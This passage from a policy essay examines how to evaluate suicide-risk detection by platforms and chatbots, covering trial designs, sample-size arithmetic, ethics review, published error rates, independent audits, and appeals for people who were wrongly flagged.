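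Veeva's trial listing, *A System of Safety (SOS)*, describes a study of 493,756 patients that introduces better suicide screening and follow-up in sequence. The study has no random assignment and uses records from the year before as its comparison, so the effects of anything else that changed since then could be mistaken for effects of the screening and follow-up.

Researchers can also compare people who score just above the threshold for a response with people who score just below it. If the threshold is 0.70, users who score 0.71 get a response and users who score 0.69 don't, but the two groups are otherwise nearly the same. A sudden difference in outcomes at 0.70 is probably an effect of the response, though the result may not apply to people who score far from the threshold.

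McCarthy and colleagues used a looser version of this comparison. Their comparison group was patients ranked just below the top 0.1%, who weren't covered by the programme. During the programme, the share of patients with a documented attempt fell by 10 points in the covered group and 4 points in the comparison group. In the earlier period, it fell by 7 and 3 points. The estimated effect is therefore (10 − 4) − (7 − 3), a reduction of 2 percentage points. Adjusting for age and sex raised it to 5 points, a surprisingly large change, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers found no effect on suicide deaths. Before adjustment, their estimate ranged from 4 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients to 15 more.

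All these designs need a reliable way to learn what happened to people. Surveys miss many of them. In the Koko trial, only 41.3% answered. Linking participants to hospital and death records avoids most of this loss. The US National Institute of Mental Health's guidance, *Conducting Research with Participants at Elevated Risk for Suicide*, tells researchers to find out in advance which personal details the record offices require. A chatbot company that has only participants' email addresses would have to ask for their names and dates of birth.

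### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 1% of flagged people attempt suicide in the following month, and a company hopes that a new response will reduce this by a fifth, to 0.8%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of people needed in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

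where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%.

| Outcome within a month | Current response | New response | People per group | Expected events, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 1% | 0.8% | about 35,000 | about 630 |
| Death by suicide | 0.02% | 0.016% | about 1.8 million | about 640 |

In the first trial, researchers would expect 350 attempts in one group and 280 in the other. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 25, so it would rarely produce a difference of 70 by itself. A trial that measures deaths needs nearly the same number of events, but deaths are 50 times rarer in this example, so it needs about 50 times as many people.

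Real trials may have to be larger still, because many people don't use what they are offered. In the trial of 18,882 outpatients, 39% of those offered the online course actively used it. At that rate, a response that cut attempts by 20% among users and did nothing for the rest would reduce attempts by 7.8% overall, assuming users and non-users started with the same risk. Detecting that reduction would take about 245,000 people per group.

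OpenAI has enough users for the smaller trial, which needs 70,000 people, less than 5% of the estimated 1.5 million who show explicit signs of risk in a week. It might also recruit enough people for a trial of deaths within months, though many of the people showing signs each week would be the same. Meta makes 19,000 emergency referrals a year, so it would need nearly four years to reach 70,000, but it could test banners or parent alerts much sooner. GoGuardian counted 18,623 students at risk of harm in a little over four years, so it would need about 16 years unless it ran a joint trial with other vendors.

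### What ethical review would ask

Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Ethics/Regulatory Call with Dr. Simons’ Demonstration Project* (2013) records a discussion between federal officials and Gregory Simon, the psychiatrist who led the outpatient trial. Simon's team planned to assign patients to groups at random before asking for consent, and then to ask only those offered a new programme. The team argued that a trial limited to volunteers would show little about how well offering the programmes works in ordinary care. Patients in the comparison group would get the same care as they would have without the trial, and everyone else could refuse the new programmes.

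The officials did not object to calling this "minimal risk", but they wanted a systematic and objective review of safety. Later reviewers were stricter. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial* (2018) reports that the safety board required quarterly analyses instead of the single one planned, and extra clinical staff on call at every site. The board's caution was justified, because one of the supposedly low-risk programmes increased self-harm.

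Reviewers would similarly ask a platform whether the comparison group gets at least the help that users get now, who responds if a participant gets worse, and who can stop the trial. NIMH notes that extra safety measures for the comparison group can reduce the difference between groups, so researchers need more participants.

No ethics board should let a company randomly withhold an ambulance from someone who is attempting suicide. In less urgent cases, a city with a mobile crisis team could randomly send either the team or the police when both are available.

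The Stanford bioethicist David Magnus notes in CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* that most technology companies fall outside the federal rules on human research. They may therefore be able to release an untested alert to everyone without approval from a review board or any other outside body.

### Marks against Barnett and Torous

Marks argues in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* that platforms and hospitals make similar predictions under very different rules. Hospitals have to follow privacy law. Their researchers need approval from an ethics board and generally publish their methods. Facebook had an internal ethics board, but the company decided when to consult it. Marks wants independent boards to approve this kind of research and independent committees to monitor running systems for safety and effectiveness. He also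 suggests that users should be able to opt out and delete predictions about them.

Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous praised Facebook's ambition in *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation* (February 2019), but wanted the company to follow the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent. New Atlas' *Facebook's suicide prevention algorithm raises ethical concerns* quotes their view that the work seemed "more fitting for public health departments than a publicly traded company".

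According to Marks, who objected to their proposal in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More*, they also blamed many of Facebook's errors on comparing each post with patterns from all users, and suggested a separate model for each person that would follow changes in risk over time. Facebook said that it scored only pieces of content, and that it deleted scores within 30 days if they were too low for review. The proposal would require the company to keep a lasting mental health profile of every user.

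Marks replied that the errors come from poor training data. Facebook didn't know which users had gone on to attempt suicide, so a personal model would learn from the same guesses. It would also fail for people who attempt suicide impulsively, with no earlier warning in their posts. He concluded that platforms should monitor less, with exceptions such as live broadcasts of an attempt.

Marks is right about the training data, but the rising number of flags alleged in the Raine case suggests that he dismisses personal histories too quickly. Researchers need outcome data to learn whether such histories improve prediction enough to justify storing them. Deleting low scores makes this harder to study, because researchers can't then compare people above and below a threshold. They could keep low scores only for people who consent to a limited study.

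Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don’t Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, rejects the comparison with medicine. Toomey argues that finding someone in immediate danger is an emergency service, and that a neighbour who calls the police doesn't have to follow health privacy law. Friends and relatives also raise false alarms and miss real danger, so in Toomey's view Facebook's software only has to do better than they do. Toomey adds that an opt-in system might leave out the people most likely to be suicidal.

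Toomey is right that the current alternative is imperfect, but a company that applies one rule to billions of people is running something more like a public screening programme than a neighbour's call about one person. The company's calls also come on top of the neighbours' calls. Christiane Woopen, a German medical ethicist, said in the Science Media Center's *Ethische Aspekte bei Facebooks Suizid-Prävention* that Facebook should have to show, with independent scientists, that its screening does more good than harm, and publish the data. Toomey also wants evidence based on actual suicide outcomes.

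In *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, Shoib, Chandradasa and colleagues (2022) reviewed 28 studies and found few quantitative evaluations of suicide prevention on Facebook. They called for large studies of whether Facebook's algorithm reduces suicide.

### What platforms should publish

| What to publish | Why it matters | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by age, language and ethnic group | An average can hide a group that the software often misreads | None for flags; OpenAI and Anthropic publish scores for their chatbots' replies |
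| Escalations by type | A mistaken police visit does more harm than a mistaken email | Meta's yearly emergency referrals; OpenAI's police referrals over violence in one quarter; Gaggle's incidents passed to schools |
| Outcomes of each type of response | Only outcomes can show whether people fared better | None; Gaggle and GoGuardian publish estimates of pupils saved or protected |
| Complaints and corrections | They reveal harm that company records miss | None known |

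Saltz and Leibowicz found that AI companies generally have public policies on self-harm but document less consistently how they detect it and how they judge success. School vendors can be even less open. One of the 14 companies studied in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* had almost no information on its website and declined to give the researchers more.

Facebook has given two explanations for the lack of outcome data. It told Marks that it usually didn't know what happened after a wellness check because first responders kept this confidential. According to a New York Times article quoted by the Science Media Center, it said it didn't track outcomes for privacy reasons. Police departments could still report how many referrals led to a rescue, a hospital stay, an injury or no action, without naming anyone.

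The VA shows that much fuller disclosure is possible. McCarthy and colleagues published the programme's cutoff, how many patients staff reached, and the results for suicide attempts and deaths. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that an updated model performs equitably across demographic groups. A platform seldom knows a user's ethnicity, so it would have to use volunteers to measure how well its model performs across ethnic groups.

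MPR News reported that Facebook worried disclosure would help people avoid detection. That worry doesn't justify hiding the number of mistaken police visits. Error rates by language are harder to decide on, because publishing them would show where detection is weakest. A company could give them to an auditor immediately and publish them after a fixed period for improving the software. Families who rely on parent alerts have a strong interest in knowing if the software works poorly in their language.

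Privacy is a more serious concern when researchers link accounts to medical records. A health agency could do the matching. With participants' consent, the company would send the agency names, birth dates and study numbers, but no messages. The agency would look up hospital visits and deaths, then give researchers only the study numbers and outcomes. The company would never learn which users had attempted suicide. Published tables could leave out groups so small that a reader might recognise someone.

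### Audits and advisory councils

Facebook told Marks that it audits whether its staff handle suicide content appropriately. Such a check can show that employees follow the company's rules, but not that the rules help users. An outside auditor could have clinicians read a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations without seeing the company's decisions. The auditor could also use system records to trace what happened to a test message. Such a trace might have settled the dispute between OpenAI and Common Sense Media over the missing parent alerts. A regulator should choose the auditor, even if the company pays, and the auditor should be free to publish its findings.

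Advisory councils usually have less power. OpenAI has an expert council on wellbeing and AI, and Anthropic has a partnership with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer for a workshop of more than 50 people, including AI company staff and people who had experienced suicidal crises. The workshop took place in OpenAI's New York offices, and participants couldn't attribute comments without permission. That rule probably helped people speak frankly, but the public can't see who objected to what.

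Experts can give good advice to a company that pays or hosts them, but their approval is weak evidence that its system is safe if the company also appoints them, decides what data they see and can ignore them in private. The safety board in the outpatient trial could insist on more frequent analyses and extra staff. A platform's safety board should have similar authority, including the power to suspend an alert that appears to be doing harm.

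### Appeals and a role for people who have been flagged

Suppose Dana was writing a play after all, and Dana's sister has already received a notice. Dana should be able to find out what triggered the flag and ask a person to review the decision. If the flag was wrong, the company should tell Dana's sister that it was wrong, remove it from any record that could affect later decisions, and include the case in its published error rate. Otherwise a mistake could last for years. Marks warns that a false prediction in a medical record may change how doctors treat a patient.

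The company can't accept every denial, because people in danger sometimes say they are fine. A successful appeal should therefore cancel the old flag without exempting Dana from future ones. An appeal can't undo a police visit or delete a hospital's records, but the company could at least confirm in writing that its report was mistaken. Dana could show that confirmation to a doctor or a school.

People who have been flagged should also help decide what researchers measure. NIMH describes growing efforts to have people with direct experience of suicide help plan studies. A study that counted only attempts and deaths would miss Ruth's fear of the police, or a teenager who no longer confides in anyone. An outside team could contact a random sample of flagged users some weeks later and ask whether the response helped, whether they would want it again, and whether they would still tell the chatbot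 the truth.

The monitoring board should have paid, voting members who have been flagged, including people who were glad of an alert, people flagged by mistake and people taken to hospital against their will. Their accounts can reveal harm that isn't in hospital records, but they can't replace a trial. They leave out people who died, and survivors may be grateful for a response that didn't make them safer.
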